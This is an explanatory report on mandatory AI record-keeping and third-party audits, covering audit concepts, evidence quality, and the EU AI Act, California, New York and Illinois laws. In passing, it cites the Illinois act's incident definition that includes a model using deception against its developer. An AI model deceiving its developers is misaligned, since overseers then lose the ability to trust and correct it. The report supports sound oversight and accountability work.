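# Mandatory AI Record-Keeping and Third-Party Compliance Audits

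## What makes an AI system or company auditable?

Mandatory record-keeping and third-party audits are two legal tools for checking whether companies that build or use AI obey the rules. A record-keeping rule requires a company to keep evidence of what it did, such as which data it used, what tests it ran, and who approved a release. An audit rule requires the company to let an outside party examine that evidence and report on it. The European Union and several US states now have record-keeping laws, and some of these laws, including one in Illinois, also require an outside audit.

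A compliance audit depends on records because the auditor usually arrives after the event, when whatever nobody wrote down is mostly lost. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency's *Statement 4*, part of a technical standard for government AI, defines auditability as the ability to trace and inspect the decisions and processes in an AI system's life cycle. This definition covers the company as well as the software. Many regulated acts, such as approving a launch or setting aside a bad test result, are carried out by people and leave no trace in the model.

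### The parts of an audit

An audit is a structured, evidence-based check of a company's claims or conduct against stated criteria. Each criterion is a rule or standard, and the claim is the company's statement that it met the criterion. The evidence is anything that bears on whether the claim is true. The audit ends with a conclusion, which is the auditor's signed judgement. *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), from ISO, the worldwide federation of national standards bodies, adds that someone must be able to verify the evidence.

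A weak criterion undermines every later step of an audit. *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (IAASB, 2013), the accounting profession's standard for checks on matters other than past financial accounts, comes with a framework that requires criteria to be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable, and rules out vague descriptions of expectations. "Run the listed tests on the final version before release" meets these requirements, but "Release models responsibly" does not, because two competent auditors could disagree about the same release without either making a mistake.

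Claims can be weak too. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, give the example of a company that says only "we thought about safety before deploying this system". An auditor could confirm that without telling anyone anything useful, so they want audits to measure companies against laws, standards and good practice as well as against their own statements. A claim can also mislead by what it leaves out. The IAASB counts omissions as misstatements, so a company that lists four passed tests but omits a fifth that it failed may have misstated its position even though every sentence it wrote is true.

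### Audits and their neighbours

Bogen (2025) complains in *Assessing AI* that people use "audit", "evaluation", "assurance" and "red-teaming" (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) almost interchangeably. The confusion matters most with capability evaluations, which measure what a system can do. For example, testers might give a model a set of hacking tasks and report how many it solved. The result describes the model, but does not show whether the company ran its own tests when it was supposed to, or acted on their results.

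Buck, a writer at the AI safety group Redwood Research, distinguishes generating facts from analysing evidence. The evaluator METR and the UK's AI Security Institute generate facts when they test for dangerous capabilities, while METR's review of a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic is an analysis of evidence. Brundage and colleagues include both activities in "frontier AI auditing". Buck thinks this is a mistake because the skills differ and one organisation gains little from doing both. Buck also expects outsiders to produce only a small part of the facts that a risk analysis needs. If that is right, auditors will work mainly from records that the company itself made, and the quality of those records will limit the quality of the audit. The distinction is useful for compliance questions regardless of who does the work, though an auditor may still need to run some tests to check the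 company's results.

Certification, inspection and internal review all overlap with auditing. Some audits lead to a certificate, which a body issues if it is satisfied that the company meets a standard, while others end in a report with no pass or fail. A government inspection may follow the same method as an audit, but the inspector has public authority and can often demand documents or start a prosecution, whereas a private auditor has only the access that a contract or statute provides. An internal review, done by the company's own staff, can be as rigorous as an audit, and some internal reviews are audits, but the reviewers depend on the company for their jobs.

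ISO classifies audits by who conducts or commissions them. In a first-party audit, an organisation audits itself or commissions an audit for its own use. In a second-party audit, the auditor has an interest in the organisation, as when a hospital audits its AI supplier. In a third-party audit, the auditor is an independent auditing organisation or a government agency.

Independent auditors have usually had less access than internal ones. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, observed that outside auditors could often see only a model's outputs, because companies guarded training data and intermediate versions as trade secrets. Internal auditors could see all of these and could act before launch. Much of the current debate about AI audits concerns how to give outside auditors similar access.

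### How sure the auditor is

Assurance is the confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to people who rely on it, and the accounting standards recognise two levels. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to reduce the risk of a wrong conclusion to an acceptably low level, then states an opinion such as "the company assessed the model before release, as the rule requires." For limited assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk of error and states a weaker conclusion, such as "nothing came to our attention to suggest that it did not."

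The second sentence can follow from a fairly serious examination or a thin one. According to the IAASB, limited assurance runs from just above the point where it adds something more than inconsequential to a reader's confidence, up to just below reasonable assurance. A reader who sees only "limited assurance" on a report therefore needs to look at what the auditor did. (Brundage and colleagues propose a separate four-level scale for AI companies.)

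If an auditor cannot obtain enough evidence for a reasonable-assurance engagement, the IAASB does not accept that as a reason to change it to limited assurance, the weaker form. Criteria that are too vague for reasonable assurance are also too vague for limited assurance.

### Records, and what makes one usable

A record is any evidence kept of what someone did, decided or observed, whether a person or a machine wrote it. Three kinds recur in AI rules. Technical documentation describes how a company designed, trained, tested and controlled a system. Logs are written automatically by a system as events happen, such as when a training run starts, a user sends a request or an engineer changes a filter. Decision records show what people chose and why, and can be as ordinary as an email. *Frontier AI Auditing* lists board minutes, approval emails, request tickets and escalation threads among the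 material an auditor might request.

Many of these records come from controls, which are company procedures, such as a required sign-off before release, meant to ensure that staff follow a rule. A well-built control leaves a record each time it operates, so the auditor can check whether it worked on each occasion instead of relying on the procedure manual.

To serve as evidence, a record should be complete, accurate, made at the time, attributable to someone, tamper-evident and retrievable. A safety test log is incomplete if it covers only the successful runs, and inaccurate if a faulty script marked refusals as failures. An auditor might discover the inaccuracy by repeating a sample of the runs. Attribution requires more than a username, and the Digital Transformation Agency suggests recording who changed a system, under what authority and why, along with the system's version. An auditor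 can't use a log that the company deleted after thirty days or that nobody can match to a model.

When a record was written affects how well it can prove compliance. Raji and colleagues found that documentation is sometimes scattered across teams or missing, and they allow internal auditors to have teams write it afterwards or to write it themselves. This is sensible for improving a product, but it produces much weaker proof of compliance. A document written in June can describe what people remember of a decision made in March, but it cannot by itself establish that they made the decision for the reasons it gives.

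Tamper-evidence lets a reader detect whether records were later altered or deleted, though it may not prevent either. Auditors normally accept records as genuine unless they have reason to doubt them, as the IAASB allows. That default is easier to defend for an invoice, since the supplier also has a copy, than for a test log stored only on the audited company's servers.

Completeness is probably the hardest property to establish. Auditors work from samples, and a sample drawn from the records a company hands over cannot reveal a record the company left out. Brundage and colleagues use the term "completeness problem" for the difficulty of confirming that a company has disclosed every relevant system, training run and governance process. One way to check is to compare two records with different origins. If the company declares three large training runs but its log of computing use shows enough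 activity for four, the auditor can ask the company to explain the difference.

### One rule, from text to evidence

California's SB 53 requires AI companies with annual revenue of $500 million or more to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and mitigate catastrophic risks, as Fortune (2026) reported. Suppose a similar but simpler rule required developers to assess catastrophic risk before deploying a model. A developer finishes its assessment on 3 March, releases the model on 10 March and declares that it complied. Checking that claim requires separate evidence for each part of the rule.

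| Words of the rule | The company's claim | Records that would support it | What an auditor would test |
|---|---|---|---|
| "assess" | We ran the tests our framework prescribes | Framework in force that day, test plan, raw test logs, final report | Repeat a sample of tests; look in the logs for runs missing from the report |
| "catastrophic risk" | We covered every risk the law names | List of risks considered, with reasons for any exclusion | Compare the list with the legal definition |
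| "before" | We finished on 3 March and released on 10 March | Times in the test logs, dated sign-off, release log | Compare dates across records with different authors |
| "deploying a model" | We released the model we tested | Version identifiers in the test logs and the release log; log of internal use | Match the versions; look for use before 3 March |

The last row depends on what counts as deployment. If the company's own engineers had worked with the model since January, it is unclear whether the company deployed it in January or in March. Brundage and colleagues count internal use as deployment when it is economically relevant. SB 53 has a separate duty for internal use. According to the bill text reproduced by the law firm Sidley, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.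 An auditor has to define "deploying" before collecting evidence, because the same log of January activity is evidence of a breach under only one of the two readings.

Suppose the developer has the test logs, the final report and a manager's signature from 3 March, but nobody recorded which version of the model the testers used. Engineers kept training the model during those weeks, so the testers could have used any of several versions, and the auditor can't connect the assessment to the released product. Testing the released model today would provide useful evidence of what it can do, but wouldn't show whether the company assessed that version in time. Even proof that the testers used the same underlying model might not be enough, because a company can change a system's risk by changing its filters, instructions or access to tools without changing the model.

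When the version record is missing, interviews or a backup may fill the gap. Otherwise, the auditor qualifies the conclusion or, if that would not be enough for readers, declines to give one or withdraws. The missing record does not show that the company broke the rule, because it may have tested the right version. If the law requires only an assessment, a company that keeps poor records is therefore harder to catch than one that keeps good records. A separate duty to keep the version record removes this advantage by making the missing record itself a breach, which the auditor can report without knowing which version the company tested in March.

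### A published policy is not proof

When a company publishes its safety commitments, outsiders can check its conduct against them and sometimes spot a contradiction. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own safety framework when it released the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" risk category for cybersecurity. The group argued that SB 53 had made such commitments legally binding. OpenAI said it had complied.

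An outside reader can compare the framework with the company's announcements and argue about what the wording required. Finding out which safeguards the staff put in place, when, and who judged them sufficient requires internal records. An auditor with access would first ask whether the framework contained a procedure for a "high" model, then whether that procedure could work, and finally whether staff followed it for this release. The auditor could answer the first question, and perhaps part of the second, from a published policy.

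Companies could publish more, but some of the evidence contains private user data, trade secrets or details that would help an attacker. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021) points out that developers have to follow good practice and be seen to follow it, although there are limits on what they can show the public. An auditor can get around those limits by examining the restricted material and reporting on it, provided that people have reason to trust the auditor.

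### Where the idea came from

Researchers and journalists did most early algorithmic audits, testing products from outside the company. One audit found that automated facial analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. Outside auditors could expose a harm, but usually only after the product's release, and they could seldom trace it to a decision inside the company.

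In January 2020, Raji and colleagues, most of them then at Google, proposed that companies audit their own AI systems. Their procedure has five stages: scoping, mapping, collecting documents, testing and reflection. Each stage produces its own documents, which together form a "transparency trail" that outsiders might later use. They borrowed practices from aerospace, medical devices and finance, and warned that the process was "necessarily boring, slow, meticulous and methodical", unlike the way AI developers work.

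*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* followed three months later, in 2020. Its lead author, Miles Brundage, also led the 2026 proposal. The report identified the lack of traceable logs as an obstacle to holding developers to their claims, and recommended that standards bodies work out audit-trail requirements for safety-critical AI. An audit trail is a time-ordered set of records from which an outsider can reconstruct who did what, when, and what changed. Much of the material for one was already available, including code changes, logs of training runs and model outputs. But unlike nuclear power and other safety-critical industries, AI had no standard for which records to keep. The report also called for a task force on how to conduct and fund third-party audits. By the end of 2021, *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* could point to a concrete proposal that combined the two ideas,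 with independent risk assessment, standardised audit trails and independent checks on whether developers followed the rules.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, from January 2026, is the fullest current auditing programme. It covers developers of the most capable models and proposes auditing the whole company rather than a single system, because a correct finding about a flagship product can still mislead if the company is running a riskier model internally with fewer restrictions. Brundage and colleagues also concede that audits need meaningful standards to check against and strong incentives to comply, neither of which an auditor can supply.

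## Which records do AI laws require companies to keep?

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, requires more kinds of records than the AI laws of California, New York and Illinois. Most of its record-keeping rules cover "high-risk" systems and do not apply until December 2027 or later. Its rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have applied since August 2025. The three states mainly require the largest developers to publish safety documents and report incidents.

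Under the Act, a system can be high-risk because of its use or because it is part of a regulated product. Annex III lists the uses, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) gives employment, education and law enforcement as examples. The products, covered in Annex I, include medical devices. A company that develops a high-risk system and puts it on the market is its provider and is responsible for most of the paperwork. An organisation that uses the system in its work is a deployer.

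### The technical file

*Article 11* of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and to keep it up to date. The documentation must contain enough information for an authority to judge whether the system complies.

The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the minimum contents of the file. The provider must describe the system's purpose, version and architecture, the computing resources used to develop it, and the main design choices and the reasons for them. Where relevant, datasheets explain where the training data came from and how the provider selected, labelled and cleaned it. The file also includes test logs and all test reports, which the responsible staff must date and sign.

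Dated, signed test reports would help an auditor establish that testing came before release. But Annex IV requires the system's version and the test reports under separate headings, and it does not expressly require each report to identify the version tested. A provider could therefore have every document on the list without a record of which version each test covered.

According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 18 Documentation Keeping*, the provider must keep the file for ten years after the system goes on the market. The same period applies to the documentation of the provider's quality management system (its internal procedures for complying), the declaration that the system conforms to the Act, and any decisions by a notified body, an organisation that an EU state has authorised to assess products. The ten years can run out while people are still using the system.

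Neither Article 11 nor Article 18 expressly requires the provider to keep superseded versions of the file. An auditor in the third year might find an accurate description of the current system and a summary of relevant changes, but no copy of the version written at launch.

Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, extended this option to "small mid-cap" companies. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes these as having fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of up to €150 million or a balance sheet of up to €129 million. A company of that size could still sell software that screens many job applicants.

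If a provider concludes that its system poses no significant risk, the Act lets it treat the system as not high-risk, even though the system's use is on the Annex III list. The provider must document that assessment before launch and show it to an authority on request.

Companies must sometimes also share records with each other. If a business turns another company's AI system into a high-risk one, for instance by giving it a new purpose, the original provider must give that business enough technical documentation to assess compliance, disclose known failure modes, and provide access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one.

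### Logs from systems in use

*Article 12* in the European Commission's text requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must capture events that help identify risks or substantial modifications, and events that the provider and deployer need to monitor the system. The provider must determine which events those are.

Only remote biometric identification systems, such as those that pick out faces in a crowd, have a minimum list of what their logs must contain. The logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The list omits inputs that produced no match, so an investigator could not use a log that met only the minimum to find people whom the system had missed.

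The law does not list the specific fields that a hiring system must log. One provider might log each applicant's data and score along with the model version, while another logs little more than start times and error messages. The second provider would have a weaker case that it had recorded the relevant events, but an authority could not name a legally required field that it had left out.

Providers must keep the logs for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Other EU or national laws, particularly data protection law, can change that period. Financial institutions instead keep the logs with the records that financial services law already requires, according to the Future of Life Institute's copy of the article.

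Deployers have a similar duty under *Article 26* in the European Commission's text. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, expects many to struggle with it. Its *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that most mid-sized companies have retention policies but often cannot prove that the policies cover their AI systems or that anyone knows how to retrieve the logs.

Both duties cover only logs the company controls. The provider may hold all the logs when a deployer uses the system on the provider's servers, but none when a deployer such as a hospital runs it on its own computers. If a third company runs the servers, who has to keep the logs will depend largely on the contracts between them.

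### Who can demand the records in Europe

Article 21 of the Act requires a provider to respond to a competent authority's reasoned request with the information needed to verify compliance, including logs under the provider's control. The European Commission's *Article 74* also gives the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data sets, remotely if appropriate, as far as its work requires.

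Source code is harder to get. The authority can get access only if it needs the code to assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements, and only after it has exhausted tests and audits based on the provider's data and documents or found them insufficient.

The right to see data sets is weakened by Article 18, which does not list them among the things a provider must keep for ten years. The documentation must describe the data, but a provider that deleted the data after training would have only the description to show. The Act requires deletion in one case. A provider may exceptionally use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, but under the 2026 amendment it must delete that data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. The provider's records must explain why it needed the data, but an auditor can't rerun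 the original test once the data is deleted.

Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality regulators, can also obtain records they need for their work. Under the amendment, they send their requests to the market surveillance authority (the national regulator that checks products on sale), which must ask the company for the records if necessary. The rights bodies can still ask companies directly where other laws give them that power.

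The amendment gives the strongest powers to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator. With some exceptions, it now supervises systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, as well as AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. Its staff can enter business premises, copy records and seal rooms, and it can appoint outside auditors to help monitor compliance. It can also order a company to keep all data and documents the Office considers necessary to check compliance. Such an order would stop routine deletion, and the article does not require a formal investigation before the Office issues one.

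### What the 2026 amendment postponed

The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The rules on files, logs and retention will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the products listed in Annex I. As of December 2026, Article 12 does not yet require any company to keep logs.

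Many systems will stay outside the rules even after those dates. A system already on the market falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly. If a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a type and model before the deadline, it can keep selling that type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

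The Commission could also reduce the record duties. By August 2027, it must specify where existing product safety laws protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and in those cases it may limit the Act's requirements, including those on documentation, logging and retention. Machinery has already moved to a separate regime, for which the Commission must write equivalent rules, including on keeping logs, to apply by August 2028.

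### General-purpose models

Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* (2026) notes that the amendment neither suspended nor deferred the existing obligations for general-purpose models, which can perform many tasks and which other companies build into their products. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to a European Commission FAQ (2025).

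Article 53 requires the provider to document how it trained and tested the model and what its evaluations found, and to give this documentation to the AI Office or a national authority on request. EU-OSHA (2024), the EU's workplace safety agency, lists Annex XI, which sets out what this documentation must contain, and Annex XII, which covers what the provider must tell companies that build on the model.

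The Annex XI file covers the model's architecture and size, the type and origin of its training data, the computing power used and the energy consumed. Providers of models that the Act classes as posing systemic risk must also include evaluation results and a description of any adversarial testing, such as red-teaming. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to keep either file unless the models pose systemic risk.

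Article 53 does not set how long the provider must keep its file, although a provider from outside the EU has to appoint a representative there who keeps a copy for ten years. Signatories to the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, commit to keeping earlier versions of the documentation for ten years after the model goes on the market and to protecting the documentation from unintended alteration. The code includes a Model Documentation Form, which collects the required information in one place and marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies building on the model.

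For an auditor, these improve on the rules for high-risk systems, which don't expressly require companies to keep old versions. But a company can decline to sign the code and show compliance another way, and even signing creates no legal presumption that it complies.

The Commission can demand the file under Article 91, and any other information it needs to check compliance. If this information is insufficient, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. It may appoint independent experts for this and request access to the model, including its source code. The Commission has been able to use these powers, and to fine providers, since 2 August 2026.

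### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, the companies above its revenue threshold that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. When they release a new model, they must publish a transparency report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

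The retention duty in SB 53 is narrow. A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions and keep the unredacted text for five years. An auditor with access to that text can compare it with the public version. The duty covers only what the company chose to put in a document for publication, so it doesn't extend to raw test logs, earlier drafts or emails in which an engineer objected to the release.

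New York's amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). New York's act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the usual deadline for incident reports to 72 hours.

Illinois also gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), that period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An auditor checking whether a report was on time would therefore need a record of who knew what, and when. Incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and a model using deception against its developer, outside a test, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

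Under the Illinois act, a company's own use of a model does not count as deployment, because the act defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party. As in California, large developers instead send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months or on another agreed schedule.

According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the Illinois law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The requirements for a framework and an annual outside audit begin a year later. Neither California nor New York requires such an audit. The developer must keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, so the retention period cannot end while the model is still in public use, as it can for the EU's technical file. The auditor may see unredacted versions of the published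 documents, but the state receives a redacted audit report, even when it asks for a copy.

In 2024, Colorado passed SB 24-205, which covers AI systems used in decisions such as hiring and lending. As enacted, it required companies using these systems to assess the risk of discrimination and to keep the assessments for at least three years after they stopped using a system. The legislature later postponed the law's start to 30 June 2026 to allow time for revisions.

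| Law | Who keeps the records | What they keep | For how long | Who can obtain or receive records | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk file | Provider | Technical documentation, quality procedures, declaration of conformity | 10 years from market release | National authorities; AI Office for some systems | 2 Dec 2027 (Annex III); 2 Aug 2028 (Annex I) |
| EU AI Act, high-risk logs | Provider and deployer, if they control the logs | Automatic event logs | At least 6 months | Same authorities | Same dates |
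| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Model provider | Documentation of training, testing, data and computing | Not set in Article 53; 10 years under the voluntary code | AI Office and national authorities | 2 Aug 2025; 2 Aug 2027 for older models |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Unredacted text of published documents | 5 years | Public gets redacted documents; state gets incident reports | 1 Jan 2026 |
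| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Large frontier developers | Unredacted text of published documents | 5 years | Public gets redacted documents; state gets incident reports | 1 Jan 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Frontier developers, mainly large ones | Unredacted text of published documents; outside audit report | 5 years; audit report for deployment plus 5 years | As in California, plus the outside auditor | 1 Jan 2027; framework and audit 1 Jan 2028 |

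### What the laws leave open

Logs have the shortest retention period, though they are the records an individual complaint is most likely to need. Suppose a hiring system rejects an applicant on 10 January 2029, and the AI Office supervises the system because one company built both it and its underlying model. In April the applicant hears that others had similar experiences and complains to the national authority, which asks the AI Office on 10 May to look into it. The AI Office has until 10 September, four months, to say whether it will act, but a company that keeps logs for only six months could have deleted the January entries on 10 July.

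The applicant could save time by complaining directly to the AI Office, and a quick retention order might preserve the logs. Six months is only the minimum, and an authority could argue that the appropriate period for a hiring system is longer. Without such an order or ruling, a company has reasons to delete logs early, since they cost money to store and often contain personal data. The AI Office has five years to act on an infringement, which is ten times the minimum retention period.

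The laws also set few rules for how companies store records. Articles 12, 18 and 19 do not prescribe a file format or require logs to be tamper-evident, so a company could comply with logs that its own administrators can edit without leaving a trace. The AI Office can fine a company for supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information, but it would first have to discover the alteration. Technical standards may supply some of this detail. The 2026 amendment, however, removed the Commission's power to impose a standard template for providers' plans to monitor systems after sale, replacing it with guidance and a voluntary template.

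In Illinois, the penalty for losing a record is unclear. The act sets fines of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations, for a list of violations that includes failing to publish a required document, report an incident or commission an audit. The list does not expressly include failing to keep the unredacted text or the audit report. The attorney general might still be able to penalize a company that destroyed them if, for instance, the company had promised in its own framework to preserve its records, because breaking the framework is on the list.

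## Which laws require an outside assessment, and what may the assessor see?

Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, will require the largest AI developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028. According to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), Illinois is the first US state to require third-party audits of AI models, although New York City already required bias audits of hiring tools and the EU's Digital Services Act required audits of the largest online platforms. California regulates AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire one. In the EU, an outside body must check some high-risk AI systems before sale, but providers assess most high-risk systems themselves.

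### Who must hire an auditor in Illinois

The audit duty applies to large frontier developers. The text that the Illinois General Assembly passed defines them by the same computing and revenue thresholds as California's SB 53. A developer meets the computing threshold once it starts training a large enough model, and later fine-tuning counts towards the computing total. Affiliates' revenue counts towards the revenue threshold. The Washington Examiner's *Pritzker signs bill mandating third-party safety audits of AI models* names Anthropic and OpenAI among the developers covered. A company that crosses the thresholds later has 90 days before the duty applies.

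The auditor checks compliance with section 10 of the act, which requires developers to publish and follow a safety framework, publish a transparency report with each new model, send summaries of risks from internal use to the state, and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report safety incidents is in section 15, so the audit does not have to cover it. A developer that reported an incident after three weeks instead of 72 hours could still receive a clean audit report. The auditor might still notice the delay, because the framework must describe how the developer responds to incidents, and section 10 requires the developer to follow its framework.

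Oddly, Illinois's act sets a stricter standard for federal law on this point. A developer may comply with the act by following a federal law that the state has designated as equivalent, but only if that law requires audits of both risk assessments and incident reporting.

Much of the audit will concern the developer's own promises. The act lists ten subjects that a framework must describe, including the thresholds for dangerous capabilities and the security of unreleased model weights (the numbers, learned in training, that determine a model's behaviour), but it doesn't set the thresholds itself. An auditor can therefore confirm that a developer defined a threshold and acted on it without judging whether the threshold was sensible. A developer that promises little will find it easier to pass.

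The developer must hire an auditor each year and publish the results within 30 days of receiving the report. But the act sets no deadline for finishing an audit, so the first public report may not appear until late 2028 or 2029.

### What the Illinois auditor may see

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting experts in frontier model safety. An accounting firm could qualify by bringing in specialists. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor that also sells consulting services to the developer has one.

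Auditors must work to "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In financial auditing, that phrase refers to established rules, but nobody has yet written an equivalent for frontier AI safety. The act also doesn't specify whether the audit must provide reasonable or limited assurance. Two auditors could therefore both report that a developer had "substantially complied" after doing very different amounts of work.

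The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything it has published under the act. "Materials" would cover test logs, approval emails and board minutes if the auditor needs them. The act does not expressly mention interviews with staff or access to the model itself. An auditor might argue that rerunning a sample of tests is necessary to check the developer's results, and the developer might reply that a model isn't a "material". The act has no procedure for settling such a dispute. It also doesn't list refusing access as a penalised violation, although the attorney general could argue that a developer that withheld evidence had failed to have the required audit performed.

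The developer may also impose security rules on the auditor to protect trade secrets and other confidential business information, cybersecurity, national security or public safety. It can require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises, and can restrict taking notes and copying, keeping or removing documents. These rules make sense for material such as a description of how to get past a model's safeguards, but they also affect the auditor's working papers, the file of tests and evidence that lets someone else check the audit.

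Suppose an auditor reads a developer's test logs on site in 2028, makes no copies, and concludes that the developer tested the version it released. In 2030 the attorney general doubts that conclusion. The auditor may have little more than a description of the logs' contents. The logs stayed with the developer, but SB 315 doesn't expressly require the developer to keep them, and if they no longer exist, nobody can repeat the auditor's work.

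### The report and its redactions

The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and include any recommendations. It must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether senior staff have real authority to carry out the framework. The auditor must list everyone involved in the audit, disclose their conflicts of interest, and describe the method and the kind of information reviewed. The lead auditor signs the report. If the auditor worked under tight restrictions, readers could learn this from the description of the method, unless the developer has redacted it.

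DLA Piper points out that no provision gives any state body an explicit right to see the unredacted report, and the enacted text supports this. The attorney general and the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security each receive a redacted copy, and even on request the act grants access only "with redactions".

Other clauses suggest that legislators expected the state to obtain the full report at least occasionally. The act exempts any unredacted audit report or auditor's working papers held by either office from freedom-of-information requests. A developer could hand over the report voluntarily, or an employee could disclose it under the act's whistleblower protections if it revealed a violation. The attorney general could also ask a court for it during a penalty case, or use investigative powers under other laws, which the act leaves intact. All of these routes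 are less certain than a right to request the report, and the attorney general must already suspect a violation to bring a penalty case.

Each redaction must be necessary for a reason the act allows, such as protecting trade secrets. State officials could challenge a redaction as unnecessary, but they can't read the redacted text. The auditor can do little to help, because the developer makes the redactions after the auditor has signed. The redaction rule is part of section 10, and the following year's auditor is entitled to the unredacted version of the previous report, so that auditor could compare the two versions and report any excessive cuts.

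The developer also has to publish a high-level summary of the findings. A summary that described the developer as compliant when the auditor had found serious failures could violate the ban on misleading statements, even if the developer had lawfully redacted the details.

The developer must keep the unredacted report "for as long as a frontier model is deployed plus 5 years", but the audit concerns the whole company, so it isn't obvious which model counts. If any deployed frontier model counts, a developer that always has one on the market must keep every report indefinitely.

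### California's rules for auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, but neither requires an AI company to undergo an audit. The CBS News headline *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* is therefore misleading.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. According to the enacted text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency must open a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. From that date, only registered auditors may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit", which is an audit of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. Registered auditors must not evaluate their own work, and the agency can remove those that break the rules.

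AB 1405 gives the auditor no right of access, so what the auditor sees depends on its contract with the company. The audit report must describe anything within the audit's scope that the auditor did not assess, and any material gaps in the evidence or access available. A company can keep an auditor away from its training logs, but the auditor must report the gap if it was material. The report goes to the company, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

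California's AB 1405 requires the auditor to keep the report, and the documentation needed to show the basis of its results, for at least ten years. This could conflict with Illinois's security rules if one firm audited the same safety framework for both states, because the developer could use its powers under the Illinois act to forbid copying. The firm might satisfy both laws by writing detailed notes, or by having the developer store the evidence under seal, but AB 1405 puts the duty on the auditor. A clause protecting audits already required by other statutes may also exempt the Illinois audits.

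The second law, SB 813, creates a higher status, independent verification organization (IVO), for AI auditors that the state designates as having expertise in assessing AI risks. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires the Government Operations Agency to publish criteria for this status by 1 January 2028. The agency must also write procedures for suspending an IVO, taking into account failures such as conflicts of interest, poor documentation and cybersecurity lapses. Each IVO will report to the agency and the legislature every year on its methods and relevant changes in its funding.

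SB 813 expressly does not require any company to hire an IVO, but it may give companies a reason to. If someone sues over harm caused by an AI system, an audit performed under a standard identified through the law is relevant but not conclusive evidence. A company could use the audit to argue that it had taken care, but the person suing could still show otherwise.

California legislators have tried several times to add audit requirements. *SB 813* (2026), a July analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, notes that an early version of SB 53 would have required large developers to undergo annual audits and send the results to the attorney general. Early versions of bills on companion chatbots and health-care AI also contained audit requirements that legislators later removed.

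### Conformity assessment in the European Union

The EU's main outside check on AI happens before a system goes on the market. Article 43 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to first complete a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a product meets legal requirements. An outside assessor takes part only for some systems, depending on what they do.

For most of the uses listed in Annex III, including hiring, education and access to credit, the provider assesses its own compliance under Annex VI. It verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, then examines the technical documentation to decide whether the AI system complies. It also checks that its development process and its plan for monitoring the system after sale match that documentation. If satisfied, it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE mark, the EU's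 sign that a product meets its rules. No outside party has to see the documentation unless an authority later asks for it.

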